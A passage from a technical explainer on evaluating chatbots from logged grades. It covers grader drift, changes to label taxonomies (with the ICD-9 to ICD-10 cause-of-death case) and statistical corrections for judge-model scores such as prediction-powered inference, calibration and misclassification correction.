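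| Task | Length of project | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image descriptions | 9 months | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Questions and answers | 3 months | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking | 3 months | 88.1% | 89.0% |

A worker's accuracy on the first five tasks predicted their accuracy in the last tenth of their work with an average error of 3.4 percentage points.

"Accuracy" here means agreement with a majority of other workers, so it would not reveal drift that affected everyone equally. Hata and colleagues checked for such drift by having new workers vote on 15,000 of the same items six months later. The new majority matched the old one 99.3% of the time.

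The workers were a favourable group, however, because all had approval ratings of at least 95% and those who lasted for 100 tasks had chosen to stay. In a separate experiment with 1,134 workers, less accurate people tended to leave when the standard for payment was high. Workers could also stop whenever they felt tired. The study measured change over each person's whole time on the project, so it could have missed a decline within a single sitting.

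The Canvas graders had to finish a queue and often judged essays and other open-ended work. The Mechanical Turk workers could leave, and they mostly wrote short descriptions of pictures rather than grading. Expert grading of chatbot answers is more like the Canvas setting if the graders have long queues and loosely defined scales. A team can't tell from these studies whether its own graders drift, so it needs to measure their drift directly.

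### Random order and hidden repeats

The easiest protection is to shuffle the outputs before grading. If a team compares two systems, graders should see both systems' outputs mixed together, without knowing which system produced each one. Drift in general strictness then affects both systems equally, as in the second row of the first table. Shuffling doesn't help if graders lose patience only with long answers, as in the fourth row.

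Random order also limits the bias from neighbouring items. Beck, Eckman and colleagues, in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, found that people's judgements changed with the order of the items. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, found in three datasets that the previous item could push the next label in either direction. A mediocre answer might look better after a terrible one. In a shuffled queue, each system's answers are equally likely to follow a terrible one, so the effect adds noise without favouring either system.

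Shuffling prevents some of the harm from drift but doesn't measure the drift. A team can measure it by showing graders some of the same outputs again later without telling them. Suppose graders see 100 chatbot answers a second time, and 20 change from good to bad while five change from bad to good. Approval has fallen by 15 percentage points, which is three standard errors. If the graders had only been careless, and equally careless both times, about as many answers would have changed in each direction.

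*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the phrase "rather than" became more common and more irritating in natural language processing (NLP) papers as more researchers used language models to write. Two of the authors labelled 1,000 uses of the phrase as annoying or legitimate, without knowing whether each came from 2019 or 2026. Because the task itself might make annotators more irritable, the study included hidden repeats. In each of two batches, each annotator saw 40 early items again later, under new identifiers.

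| | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats with the same label both times | 61 of 80 | 67 of 80 |
| Changed to "annoying" | 3 | 2 |
| Changed from "annoying" | 4 | 0 |
| 2026 uses labelled annoying, first batch | 11.5% | 5.6% |
| 2026 uses labelled annoying, second batch | 11.6% | 10.0% |

The repeats showed no clear drift, but the second annotator's rate nearly doubled between the batches. The repeats could not test that jump because each one compared two judgements within the same batch. Showing some first-batch items again in the second batch would have tested it directly. Eighty repeats are also few for a rare label, since a rise from 5.6% to 10.0% would change only three or four of them.

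Drift affects the comparison between years less than it affects either year's rate. Both annotators saw the two years in random order, so, as Zamaraeva and colleagues point out, drift shifts all groups alike. Across both batches, the first annotator found 1.6% of the 2019 uses annoying and 11.5% of the 2026 ones. Growing irritation could still affect some phrasings more than others. All four of the 2019 uses that annoyed the first annotator were in the second batch.

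Graders may also recognise a hidden repeat and remember their first answer, which makes them look more consistent than they are. Hidden repeats also don't reveal a mistake that a grader makes both times.

### Anchor items

*Anchor items* are outputs whose correct grades a team already knows, for example because several experts have agreed on them. Mixed in with the ordinary work, they can reveal mistakes that a grader makes every time. They also allow a correction. Let h be the share of good anchors that graders approve, f the share of bad anchors that they approve, and m the average recorded grade of a system. Then

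corrected value = (m − f) / (h − f)

If graders approve 80% of good anchors and 20% of bad ones, the new chatbot's average grade of 0.668 becomes (0.668 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 0.78 after correction. With 100 anchors of each kind, uncertainty about the two approval rates gives this corrected value a standard error of about 0.05. The same uncertainty adds only about 0.015 to the standard error of the difference between the two chatbot versions, because errors in the approval rates move both corrected values in the same direction.

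The anchors must resemble the outputs that carry the most weight. If nine in ten anchors are short answers, they provide little evidence of whether graders have stopped reading the long ones, which determine most of the new version's value. Using separate values of h and f for short and long answers would address this, but it would require more anchors.

Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend relabelling a small fixed set of items at the start of each batch, which would reveal drift from one batch to the next. It would miss graders who tire partway through a batch, so a team should spread these items throughout and occasionally replace them, before graders learn to recognise them. Hata and colleagues suggest using fewer such checks for workers who have proved reliable. That saves money if their quality is stable, but it also makes a decline harder to detect.

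Abdulmumin and colleagues also recommend that all annotators finish each batch within a short window, such as 48 hours, and pause to rest or discuss the labelling standards if the average run of identical labels exceeds 1.8. But the normal run length depends on the mix of labels, as the calculation for the Setswana tweets showed, so a better alarm would compare each grader's runs with those in a shuffled copy of the same labels. This works only if the graders received the items in random order.

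If a team graded its log without anchors or repeats, it can still have fresh graders regrade some of the stored outputs. In the fourth row of the first table, drift lowered the average grade of long answers from 0.80 to 0.70. The team could regrade all 100 long answers and a random 100 of the short ones, in mixed order and without showing the original grades. If the new averages were 0.80 and 0.60, the estimate for the new version would rise by 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.09, from 0.69 to the correct 0.78. Regrading only the answers originally marked as bad would be a mistake, because it could only raise the estimate. The fresh graders must also apply the original label definitions, or the correction will include the effect of changed definitions as well as drift.

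### Modelling how strict each grader is

Educational testing has its own statistical models for this problem, because exam boards must compare candidates whose essays went to different markers. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes the most common one, the *many-facet Rasch model*, which Linacre introduced in 1989. For a grade of good or bad, a simplified version is

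log(p / (1 − p)) = quality of the output − difficulty of the task − severity of the grader

where p is the probability that the grader marks the output as good. Letting a grader's severity vary from week to week turns this into a model of drift.

In the model, a constant change in strictness also need not shift all grades by the same amount. Suppose every grader's severity rises by 0.5. The chance of approval falls from 80% to 71% for one answer and from 60% to 48% for another. If all the chatbot's answers of a given length were equally good, its old version would then score 0.50 and its new version 0.68. The difference between them would grow from 0.16 to about 0.19, even with random order. The equal shift in the derivation is therefore an approximation for grades between 0 and 1, though the ranking would not change in this example.

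The basic model assumes that graders differ in strictness but are equally able to tell good work from bad. *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) contrasts it with *hierarchical rater models*, which also estimate each grader's discrimination, or ability to distinguish levels of quality. Fatigue may reduce discrimination without changing strictness. If a grader's discrimination halved, approval rates of 80% and 60% could become 67% and 55%, shrinking the difference much as careless errors do.

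*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) lets discrimination change smoothly as a grader scores more items, so it can rise with practice or fall with fatigue. A separate term captures the influence of the previous item. The paper illustrates the model with ratings of smells, for which the order of presentation had been recorded. The same family of models can also describe judge models, whose severity may shift between versions. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined this for essay scoring.

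All these models need a way to separate a strict grader from a poor set of outputs. If one person grades every answer in January and another grades every answer in March, a fall in the average grade could come from either the grader or the answers. Having both people grade some of the same answers resolves this, as does randomly assigning answers to graders in each period. Many product logs have neither, because each grade is one user's reaction to a reply nobody else saw. The practical option then is to have trained graders score a sample of the stored replies, although their grades may measure something different from what users liked.

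## What happens when the labels change meaning?

Even if graders stay consistent, their grades stop being comparable with older ones when the team rewrites the grading instructions. Those instructions include the *label taxonomy*, which is the set of categories that graders may assign, with their definitions. If a company narrows its definition of "harmful", an output that counted as harmful in last year's log may count as acceptable now. An estimate based on last year's grades still measures harm under the old definition.

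As with grader drift, no check on the importance weights can detect such a change, because the weights don't depend on the grades.

### How taxonomies change

MLCommons, an industry association that develops AI benchmarks, has already revised its list of hazards. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) listed 13 categories and predicted that the list would need frequent updates. Version 1.0, which Ghosh, Luger and colleagues describe in *AILuminate* (2025), has 12. It merges elections into "specialized advice", which also covers financial, health and legal advice.

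Meta's *Llama Guard 3*, a model that checks conversations for unsafe content, still has a separate category for elections and adds one for abuse of code interpreters, the tools that let a chatbot run programs. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* page describes the categories as the 13 MLCommons hazards plus one. Graders working from the original 13 would have had to put code interpreter abuse under another label or call it safe.

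Other revisions *split* a category. *Continual Learning with Evolving Class Ontologies* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2022) describes Mapillary, a set of labelled street photographs for self-driving cars, which grew from 66 classes to 116. Its "sidewalk" class became "sidewalk" and "driveway". Some of the added classes, such as "traffic island", came from a catch-all class for everything without its own label, so adding a category can also be a kind of split.

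Removing a category works like a merge if all its outputs move to one other category, and like a split if graders have to distribute them among several.

The hardest change to notice is when a label's boundary moves but its name stays the same or similar. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes a Google model that screens images. Its developers re-annotated images from an existing dataset and found that some labeled "violence" did not violate their own policy on "violence and gore", and some labeled "sexual" did not count as "sexually explicit". A boundary can also move without a new rule, when graders reinterpret a criterion after seeing more outputs.

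### Which old labels can be converted?

A *mapping matrix* shows where the outputs with each old label go under the new taxonomy. Let pₖ be the share of outputs with old label k, and Mₖⱼ the fraction of those outputs that get new label j. Then

share with new label j = Σₖ pₖ Mₖⱼ

Suppose a new taxonomy merges "rude" and "off-topic" into "low quality", and splits "borderline" off from "harmful":

| Old label | Share of log | Harmful | Borderline | Low quality | Acceptable |
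|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8% | ? | ? | 0 | 0 |
| Rude | 3% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Off-topic | 2% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Acceptable | 87% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The merge needs no new grades, because every rude or off-topic output becomes "low quality", which makes up exactly 5% of the log. The split leaves two unknown proportions that must add up to 1, so the new harmful rate could be anything from 0% to 8%. A larger log with the same old labels would not narrow that range.

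The problem can be worse when the boundary between acceptable and harmful moves. If the new guidelines also reclassified some acceptable outputs as harmful, the last row would contain unknown entries too, and the old labels would be consistent with a harmful rate as high as 95%.

### Double coding

To fill in the unknown entries, a team can use *double coding*, which means grading the same outputs under both taxonomies. If the log has 10,000 outputs, 800 of them have the old label "harmful". Graders take 100 of these at random, apply the new definitions, and find that 70 are still harmful. The estimated new rate is

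0.08 × 0.70 = 5.6%

The 70% has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, so its 95% interval runs from 61% to 79%. Multiplying by 0.08 gives an interval of about 4.9% to 6.3% for the harmful rate in this log. For the broader population of prompts, the interval is slightly wider, 4.8% to 6.4%, because the 8% is also an estimate.

This calculation assumes that no output outside the old "harmful" category has become harmful. Checking that assumption takes many grades. If graders also double-coded 100 of the other 9,200 outputs and found none that had become harmful, up to about 3% of the 9,200 could still have become harmful, which would add as much as 2.7 points to the 5.6%. If they double-coded 1,000 and found none, the most it could add would be about 0.3 points.

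It also helps to have the same graders apply both definitions, instead of reusing the old grades. Otherwise, the 30 changed labels may partly reflect stricter or more lenient graders. For example, if today's graders would call only 90 of the 100 outputs harmful under the old definition, the new wording accounts for 20 of the changes and the difference in graders accounts for the other 10.

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, uses double coding whenever it revises a content policy. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts regrade a reference set under the new policy. The company then charts how many items moved between each pair of labels, which it calls the "policy delta". But the reference set deliberately includes extra rare and difficult cases, so its labels may change more often than those in ordinary traffic. To estimate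 the new rate for a log, a team must sample that log at random or correct for each item's chance of selection.

### When the new system writes more borderline outputs

The 70% figure applies to outputs of the logging policy. A different system may produce another mix of harmful and borderline outputs, even though both had the same old label. Suppose the true shares are as follows:

| Label under the new taxonomy | Logging policy | Target policy | Importance weight |
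|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 5.6% | 2.8% | 0.5 |
| Borderline | 2.4% | 7.2% | 3 |
| Anything else | 92% | 90% | 0.98 |

Weighting the old labels gives (560 × 0.5 + 240 × 3)/10,000 = 10%, which is the target policy's correct harmful rate under the old definition. If the analyst multiplies this by 0.70, the estimate under the new definition is 7.0%, but the true rate is 2.8%. The team would conclude that the new system is more harmful than the old one, though it produces half as many harmful outputs. The average weight is 1.00 and the ESS is about 9,000, so the usual checks would not reveal the error.

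The analyst can correct this by using the importance weights in the double-coded sample too. The 70 harmful outputs have a total weight of 70 × 0.5 = 35, and the 30 borderline ones have a total weight of 30 × 3 = 90. The weighted fraction that is still harmful is 35/125, or 28%. Multiplying by 10% gives 2.8%, with a 95% interval of about 1.9% to 3.7%.

This works only if the weights are usable, which they often aren't for long text. Graders can instead apply the new definitions to fresh outputs from the new system, which avoids the weights and the old labels but requires grading many outputs when harm is rare. A hundred fresh outputs would contain only about three harmful ones, and the team would need roughly 1,300 to match the precision of the weighted sample.

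### A documented case: causes of death

The best-documented example of a changed taxonomy comes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which countries use to code causes of death. The United States moved from the ninth revision to the tenth in 1999, and the number of categories rose from about 5,000 to about 8,000. To measure the effect, Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, used 1.85 million deaths from 1996 coded under both revisions. For each cause, they calculated a *comparability ratio*:

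comparability ratio = deaths coded to the cause under ICD-10 / deaths coded to it under ICD-9

| Cause of death | Ratio | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza and pneumonia | 0.70 | Coders more often choose the illness that led to the pneumonia |
| Septicemia (blood poisoning) | 1.19 | Coders now choose it over pneumonia, and it includes septic shock |
| Alzheimer's disease | 1.55 | It now includes most deaths formerly coded as presenile dementia |
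| Cancer | 1.01 | Deaths moved in and out in similar numbers |

Recorded deaths from influenza and pneumonia fell from 91,871 in 1998 to 63,686 in 1999, an apparent drop of 30.7%. Multiplying the 1998 figure by the ratio gives 64,144, so the real drop was 0.7%. The revision also changed rankings. Alzheimer's disease was outside the ten leading causes of death in 1996 under ICD-9 but ranked eighth under ICD-10.

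The cancer ratio shows why a mapping matrix is more informative than a single number. Many deaths moved from pneumonia to cancer, while others moved from cancer to HIV or to tumours of uncertain type. A ratio near 1 means only that the total barely changed. The same ratio could be wrong for a population with a different mix of these deaths.

That happened with Alzheimer's disease. In 1996, 21,397 deaths were coded to Alzheimer's under ICD-9 and 11,877 to presenile dementia. By 1998, presenile dementia deaths had risen to 15,672, but Alzheimer's deaths only to 22,725. Anderson and colleagues therefore put the ratio for 1998 at no less than about 1.69, and thought it could reach 1.8 or 1.9 for 1999. Applying the 1996 ratio to the 1998 figure would miss about 3,100 deaths. As with the 70% in the harmful-output example, the correction failed because the mix within the affected categories had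 changed.

The preliminary study left out most of the records that needed manual coding, about a fifth of the total, but the omission seems to have mattered little for these causes. *Comparability ratio*, a page the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention updated in September 2026, gives final ratios of 0.697 for influenza and pneumonia and 1.58 for Alzheimer's. It also warns against applying them to particular age groups, races or sexes, which may have a different mix of causes of death.

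A correction's confidence interval can also leave out other sources of error. The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratio Table* estimates that the state's 1998 septicemia deaths would have been 379 under ICD-10, with an interval of 375.3 to 382.7. The department compares this with the 376 deaths in 1999 and concludes that mortality did not change substantially. But the interval includes only the uncertainty in the ratio used for the conversion, and a yearly count of this size typically varies by about 20 by chance.

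Comparisons become especially misleading when the groups were coded under different revisions. *The impact on relative risk estimates of inconsistencies between ICD-9 and ICD-10* used about 2.3 million deaths coded both ways. It estimated the classification's sensitivity, meaning the share of a category's deaths that the other revision also places there, at between 26% and 100%. The paper concludes that such inconsistencies can substantially distort risk estimates when exposure to a hazard is strongly related to the revision used. A team makes the same mistake if it compares an old system's old labels with a new system's new ones. In the harmful-output example, even an unchanged system would appear to improve from 8% to 5.6%.

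### Choosing a repair

The table compares six approaches to estimating the target policy's true harmful-output rate, which is 2.8% in the example. All six apply the correct importance weights to the log.

| Repair | New grades | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrade the whole log | 10,000 | Graders apply the new definitions correctly | 2.8% |
| Regrade all outputs with the affected label | 800 | No other label is affected | 2.8% |
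| Double-code a sample and weight it | 100 | No other label is affected, and the sample is random | 2.8% (1.9–3.7%) |
| Double-code a sample and use one correction factor | 100 | Both systems have the same mix of harmful and borderline outputs | 7.0% (6.1–7.9%) |
| Compare only a stable category | None | The broader category answers the team's question | 10% harmful or borderline |
| Report bounds | None | No other label is affected | 0–10% |

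The fourth approach gives a wrong answer with a narrow interval around it. The stable category is reliable, since "harmful or borderline" means the same as the old "harmful". But its rate rises from 8% to 10% with the new system, which makes the system look worse and hides the fall in serious harm. The bounds are valid, but they can't show which system is less harmful.

Another way to save money is to search for the outputs that a rule change probably affects. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a content-moderation system whose operators find potentially affected cases by keyword and by similarity of meaning, and whose moderators then correct the labels. Any affected cases the search misses keep their old labels. If the search found 200 of the 240 borderline outputs in the logging policy's 10,000 records, the log's harmful rate would be 6.0% instead of 5.6%. The team should also regrade a random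 sample of the outputs that the search did not find.

A judge model could cheaply regrade the whole log. At Pinterest, replacing the majority vote of three people with a language model made one kind of measurement over 30 times cheaper. But models can have trouble following a changed rule. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 265 images, each under several policies. For example, a policy for medical education allows some nudity that a family policy blocks. The test paired cases where the same image should pass under one policy and fail under another, and a pair counted as correct only if the model got both right.

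| Model | Pairs with both judgements correct |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.6% |
| The researchers' own model, trained on such pairs | 72.1% |

Random guessing would get about 25% of pairs right. Llama Guard 4 scored far below that because it usually gave the same answer under both policies. People judged 88–90% of single cases correctly, but the paper doesn't report their accuracy on pairs. The researchers chose images close to policy boundaries, so the models would probably do better on a typical log, but outputs near a boundary are the ones whose labels change when it moves. The test covered only images, and newer models may do better.

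A highly accurate judge can still get the harmful rate wrong. In Pinterest's tests, GPT-5 with one prompt was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than a single non-expert, but the share of items it marked as violations was 15 points higher. A judge's errors may mostly go in one direction, and regrading more outputs with the same judge won't cancel them out.

To convert an old log to new labels, an analyst needs some outputs that have both the old and new labels. A classifier can learn from two sets of labels on different images, so research on training classifiers gives different advice. *Continual Learning with Evolving Class Ontologies* recommends labelling new images instead of relabelling old ones, because this produces more training data. On one dataset of plants and animals, Lin and colleagues reached 84.3% accuracy by combining old broad labels with new detailed ones, compared with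 84.5% using detailed labels for everything. *CLEO* (2024) also studies training on evolving classes, with self-driving cars as a motivating example.

### What the log must store

Each grade in a log should have a taxonomy version, a link to the exact guideline text, and the date of grading. Pinterest ties every label to a fixed version of its policy, so later edits can't change what an old label meant.

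The people who apply a taxonomy may change how they interpret it, even if its name stays the same. ICD-10 at first required coders to see the word "motor" before they could record a motor vehicle accident, which gave a comparability ratio of 0.85. American officials then decided that any accident on a highway or road should count, and the ratio rose to 0.98. Anderson and colleagues warned that some states might have released data without this change, so two files labeled "ICD-10" could count different accidents.

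The log can also store the facts behind each grade. Song and colleagues recorded attributes of each image, such as whether it showed a real weapon or had a medical context, and used fixed rules to turn them into labels for each policy. If graders recorded similar details about a chatbot's answers, the team could apply a revised rule to the old log without regrading it, as long as the rule depended only on those details.

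## Can predicted grades or a judge model fill the gaps in the log?

If a team can run its new system, it can have the system answer a sample of prompts, score the answers with a judge model, and use a small number of reference grades to correct the judge's errors. This approach doesn't reweight old outputs, so it needs neither overlap nor output probabilities. But if the reference grades are for the old system's outputs, the estimate is right only when the judge's average error is the same for both systems.

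### Correcting a judge with reference grades

Suppose the judge in the chatbot example favors long answers too much. It approves 65% of short answers and 95% of long ones, while experts approve 60% and 80%. The new version's average judge score is then 0.1 × 0.65 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.92, although its true value is 0.78.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a correction for such errors, now known as PPI. It adds the judge's average error on a graded sample to the average judge score:

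PPI = (1/N) Σⱼ ĝⱼ + (1/n) Σᵢ (gᵢ − ĝᵢ)

The first average covers N fresh outputs that have only a judge score ĝ, and the second covers n outputs that also have a reference grade g. If experts grade a random sample of the new version's own answers, they will find that the judge's scores are 0.14 too high on average, and the estimate becomes 0.92 − 0.14 = 0.78. The correction works no matter how biased the judge is.

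*PPI++* (2023) points out that a poor judge can still make PPI's intervals wider than those from the reference grades alone. It therefore multiplies the judge's scores by a factor λ, chosen to suit their quality. Setting λ to 0 leaves the judge out of the estimate, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. The estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes.

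The table shows the standard error for the new version with 200 reference grades and 5,000 judge scores. Without a judge, the standard error would be 0.029.

| Judge | λ = 1 | Best λ |
|---|---|---|
| Approves 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones | 0.027 | 0.024 |
| Approves 60% of good answers and 50% of bad ones | 0.044 | 0.029 |

With the best λ, the first judge makes 200 reference grades as informative as 300. The second adds almost no information, but it doesn't make the estimate worse.

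Often the only reference grades are for the old system's outputs. Xiang and colleagues show what happens if a team uses those instead:

bias of PPI = E(g − ĝ) on the old system's outputs − E(g − ĝ) on the new system's outputs

The judge scores the old version, which mostly gives short answers, 0.06 too high and the new one 0.14 too high. The bias is −0.06 − (−0.14) = 0.08, so PPI gives 0.86 instead of 0.78. Grading more of the old version's answers would not reduce this bias. The bias would be zero if the judge scored both versions too high by the same amount.

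### Does the correction carry over to a new system?

*Calibration* replaces each judge score with the average reference grade for answers with that score, instead of adding one average error to every score. If answers with a judge score of 0.9 have an average expert grade of 0.7, calibration replaces 0.9 with 0.7. A mapping learned on the old system's outputs gives the right value for the new system only if it is still right on average for the new system's outputs, a condition called *calibration transport*.

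Landesberg and Narayan test this condition directly:

1. The judge scores the old system's outputs, and the reference grader grades a small random share of them.
2. The analyst fits a curve from judge scores to reference grades. The curve can also take the answer's length into account, since judges often favour long answers.
3. The new system answers the prompts, the judge scores its answers, and the curve converts the scores into predicted grades.
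4. The reference grader grades perhaps 50 to 200 of the new answers. If the average difference between these grades and the predicted ones is clearly not zero, the audit fails.

After a failure, the team can fit a new curve with grades from the new system, or decline to report an absolute score.

In the Arena benchmark, three systems passed the audit: the identical copy of the logging model, the differently prompted version and the larger model. The deliberately unhelpful system failed because its predicted grades were 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5 provided the reference grades, so the test shows that a cheap model's scores can stand in for an expensive model's. It doesn't show that either model's scores match human judgement.

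Passing an audit is weaker evidence than failing one. If individual prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, an audit with 100 reference grades has a standard error of 0.02. It would miss a bias of 0.02 about five times out of six, and a bias of that size can change which of two similar systems looks better. Detecting it four times out of five would take nearly 800 grades. Errors can also cancel, for example if the judge scores long answers too high and short ones too low. The average would then be right for that system overall but too high for users who mostly get long answers.

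### Intervals and the number of reference grades

Raw judge scores ranked 91% of the Arena pairs correctly, close to the 94% for calibrated scores. But the 95% confidence intervals from raw scores missed the true value in all 50 repetitions. The intervals accounted only for sampling noise, which was several times smaller than the raw scores' typical error of 0.083.

Calibrating the scores was not enough to fix this, because the curve is itself an estimate. Landesberg and Narayan compared several ways of calculating intervals after calibration:

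| Method | How often 95% intervals contained the truth |
|---|---|
| Treat the curve as exact | 15–52% |
| Add an allowance for uncertainty in the curve | 70–89% |
| Refit the curve on 2,000 resampled datasets and add a PPI-style correction | 93–99% |

These figures exclude the unhelpful system, whose calibration did not carry over. Getting a correct interval for the other systems therefore requires identifying the unhelpful one first.

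With 1,000 prompts and 50 reference grades, about 90% of the variance came from uncertainty in the curve. Buying more judge scores would have helped little. For a fixed budget, the best ratio of reference grades to judge scores is

√(cost of a judge score / cost of a reference grade) × √(calibration variance / evaluation variance)

where each variance is the amount contributed by a single grade or score. A reference grade cost about 16 times as much as a judge score, and the formula gives a ratio of 17%, compared with the 5% in this example.

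Grading everything with GPT-5 would have cost $55 for five systems, while the judge with 5% reference grades cost $4.05, about 14 times less. The $4.05 excludes the audits. At the same price per grade, 200 audit grades for each of the four new systems would add $1.76, making the judge about nine times cheaper than full grading. Human experts charge far more per grade, so the audits would take up a larger share of the budget if experts supplied the grades.

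### When the share of good answers changes

Calibration can give a wrong estimate even if the judge treats both systems alike. Suppose a judge approves 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, whichever version of the chatbot wrote them. It approves 67% of the old version's answers. Of the old version's answers, 83% of those approved and 19% of those rejected are good. The judge approves 77% of the new version's answers. Applying the old version's 83% and 19% to the new version gives an estimate of 0.77 × 0.83 + 0.23 × 0.19 = 0.68, ten points below the true value of 0.78.

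The old percentages are wrong for the new version because the new version gives more good answers. Its approved answers are good 91% of the time, and its rejected answers are good 34% of the time. Calibration moves the estimate towards the old version's average, and moves it further when the judge is less informative.

*Misclassification correction* avoids this problem by using the judge's error rates instead, as the anchor-item correction does for human graders. The judge's *sensitivity*, q₁, is the share of good answers it approves, and its *specificity*, q₀, is the share of bad answers it rejects. For a judge with approval rate p, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the true value V as

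V = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For the new version, this is (0.768 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.78. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen proposed the formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adapted it to judge models.

Landesberg and Narayan compared calibration with misclassification correction on 9,999 pairs of Chatbot Arena replies, where the judge predicted which reply was preferred. They varied the share of pairs won by the first reply in the calibration data and kept it at about 51% in the test data. Calibration's estimate was 0.14 too low when the share in the calibration data was 30%, and 0.14 too high when it was 70%. Misclassification correction had an average bias below 0.007 throughout. When the shares matched, calibration was more accurate, with a typical error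 of 0.009 against 0.032. Calibration uses the judge's whole score, whereas misclassification correction reduces each score to a yes or a no.

### A judge scoring its own code

The same weakness may explain a result that looks like self-preference. Landesberg and Narayan had GPT-4o-mini predict whether programs would pass their unit tests, and calibrated those predictions using programs written by GPT-4o. When GPT-4o-mini judged its own programs, the estimated pass rate was 6.5 percentage points too high. Landesberg and Narayan attribute the error to the judge scoring its own work, and advise against letting a model judge itself without an audit.

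GPT-4o's programs passed 87.4% of the time and GPT-4o-mini's passed 80.9%, a gap of 6.5 points. A judge that could not distinguish working code from broken code would have produced the same 6.5-point error, because calibration would have given every program GPT-4o's average. This judge was only slightly better than guessing on code, since its sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.05 and guessing gives 1. A system told to write buggy programs passed 56.0% of the time, but the estimate for it was 28 points too high, so the estimate captured only about 3 of the 31 points between that system and GPT-4o.

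No other judge scored the same programs, so the experiment cannot separate self-preference from a lack of information. The two systems that passed the audit had pass rates of 87.2% and 87.4%, so even an uninformative judge would have given the right answer for them.

### Sharing one correction between two models

Misclassification correction assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for every system. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when these rates differ between systems. The correction divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, known as *Youden's J*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. This division magnifies the error from any mismatch. If the chatbot's judge approved 50% of the new version's bad answers instead of 30%, the new version's raw score would be 0.81, which is 0.03 too high. The correction based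 on the old error rates would give 0.85, which is 0.07 too high.

Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma's true accuracy was 0.048 higher. The table shows the estimated difference, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −0.127 (−0.173 to −0.079) | −0.115 (−0.165 to −0.063) |
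| Misclassification correction, shared error rates | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) | −0.218 (−0.341 to −0.117) |
| Misclassification correction, separate error rates | −0.002 (−0.635 to 0.528) | −0.066 (−0.641 to 0.346) |
| PPI++, with grades for each model | 0.149 (0.059 to 0.237) | 0.137 (0.042 to 0.224) |

Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made the wrong estimate worse, and its interval still excluded zero. Both judges could assess Qwen's answers moderately well, with a J of 0.38 and 0.53, but were little better than guessing on Gemma's, at 0.09 and 0.18. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the intervals were too wide to use. PPI++ got the direction of the difference right but overstated its size, even with twice as many reference grades. Since PPI++ is unbiased when the graded answers are a random sample, the overstatement may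 come from an unlucky split of the questions.

A team can detect such a mismatch by estimating J separately for each model, but this requires reference grades for both, so much of the grading saved by sharing is lost. The check can also miss a problem. On mathematics questions, the two models differed by only 0.003, and the values of J were statistically compatible with being equal. The shared correction still gave clear differences of −0.089 and −0.057, while PPI++ gave −0.009 and −0.008.

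### When the judge model changes

A correction learned for one version of a judge model may be wrong for the next. As with grader drift, a new system gains an undeserved advantage if the judge becomes more lenient after scoring the old one. Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so the team may not know that the judge has changed.

Landesberg and Narayan recommend storing the judge's exact version, instructions and settings with every score, and periodically repeating the transport audit on fresh reference grades. A cheaper check is to keep a few hundred answers and have the judge rescore them before each evaluation. Because the answers don't change, a clear shift in their average score must come from the judge or its settings. Rescoring can't detect drift in the experts' reference grades.

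Replacing a judge takes little work if the team has kept the graded outputs. The reference grades still apply to those outputs, so the new judge only has to score them again, as Fiedler notes. The team should also have the new judge rescore the old system's other outputs, so that the same judge has scored both systems.

Random expert checks can limit the damage from changes that nobody notices. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (Zhang, Huang and Jin, 2026) describes such a scheme for labelling cells in microscope images. For each cell, a model produces a set of plausible labels, and experts review the cell if the set contains more than one. Experts also check a random 10% of every batch. If the true label is missing from too many sets in that sample, the software makes the sets larger in the next batch, which sends more cells to experts.

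They prove that this keeps the long-run error rate near a chosen limit even if the cells or the model change in arbitrary ways. In their tests with a 10% limit, the error rate stayed below 10% while up to 70% of cells skipped expert review. Errors can still exceed the limit for a while after a sudden change. The guarantee also doesn't make an average grade accurate. If 10% of labels are wrong and all the errors favour one system, that system's score could be off by 0.10. A team that wants a policy value could use the randomly checked outputs in PPI instead.

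### Is the doubly robust estimator safer?

The doubly robust estimator's guarantee holds if either the predictions or the propensities are correct. In *Demystifying Double Robustness*, Kang and Schafer (2008) simulated cases where both are somewhat wrong.

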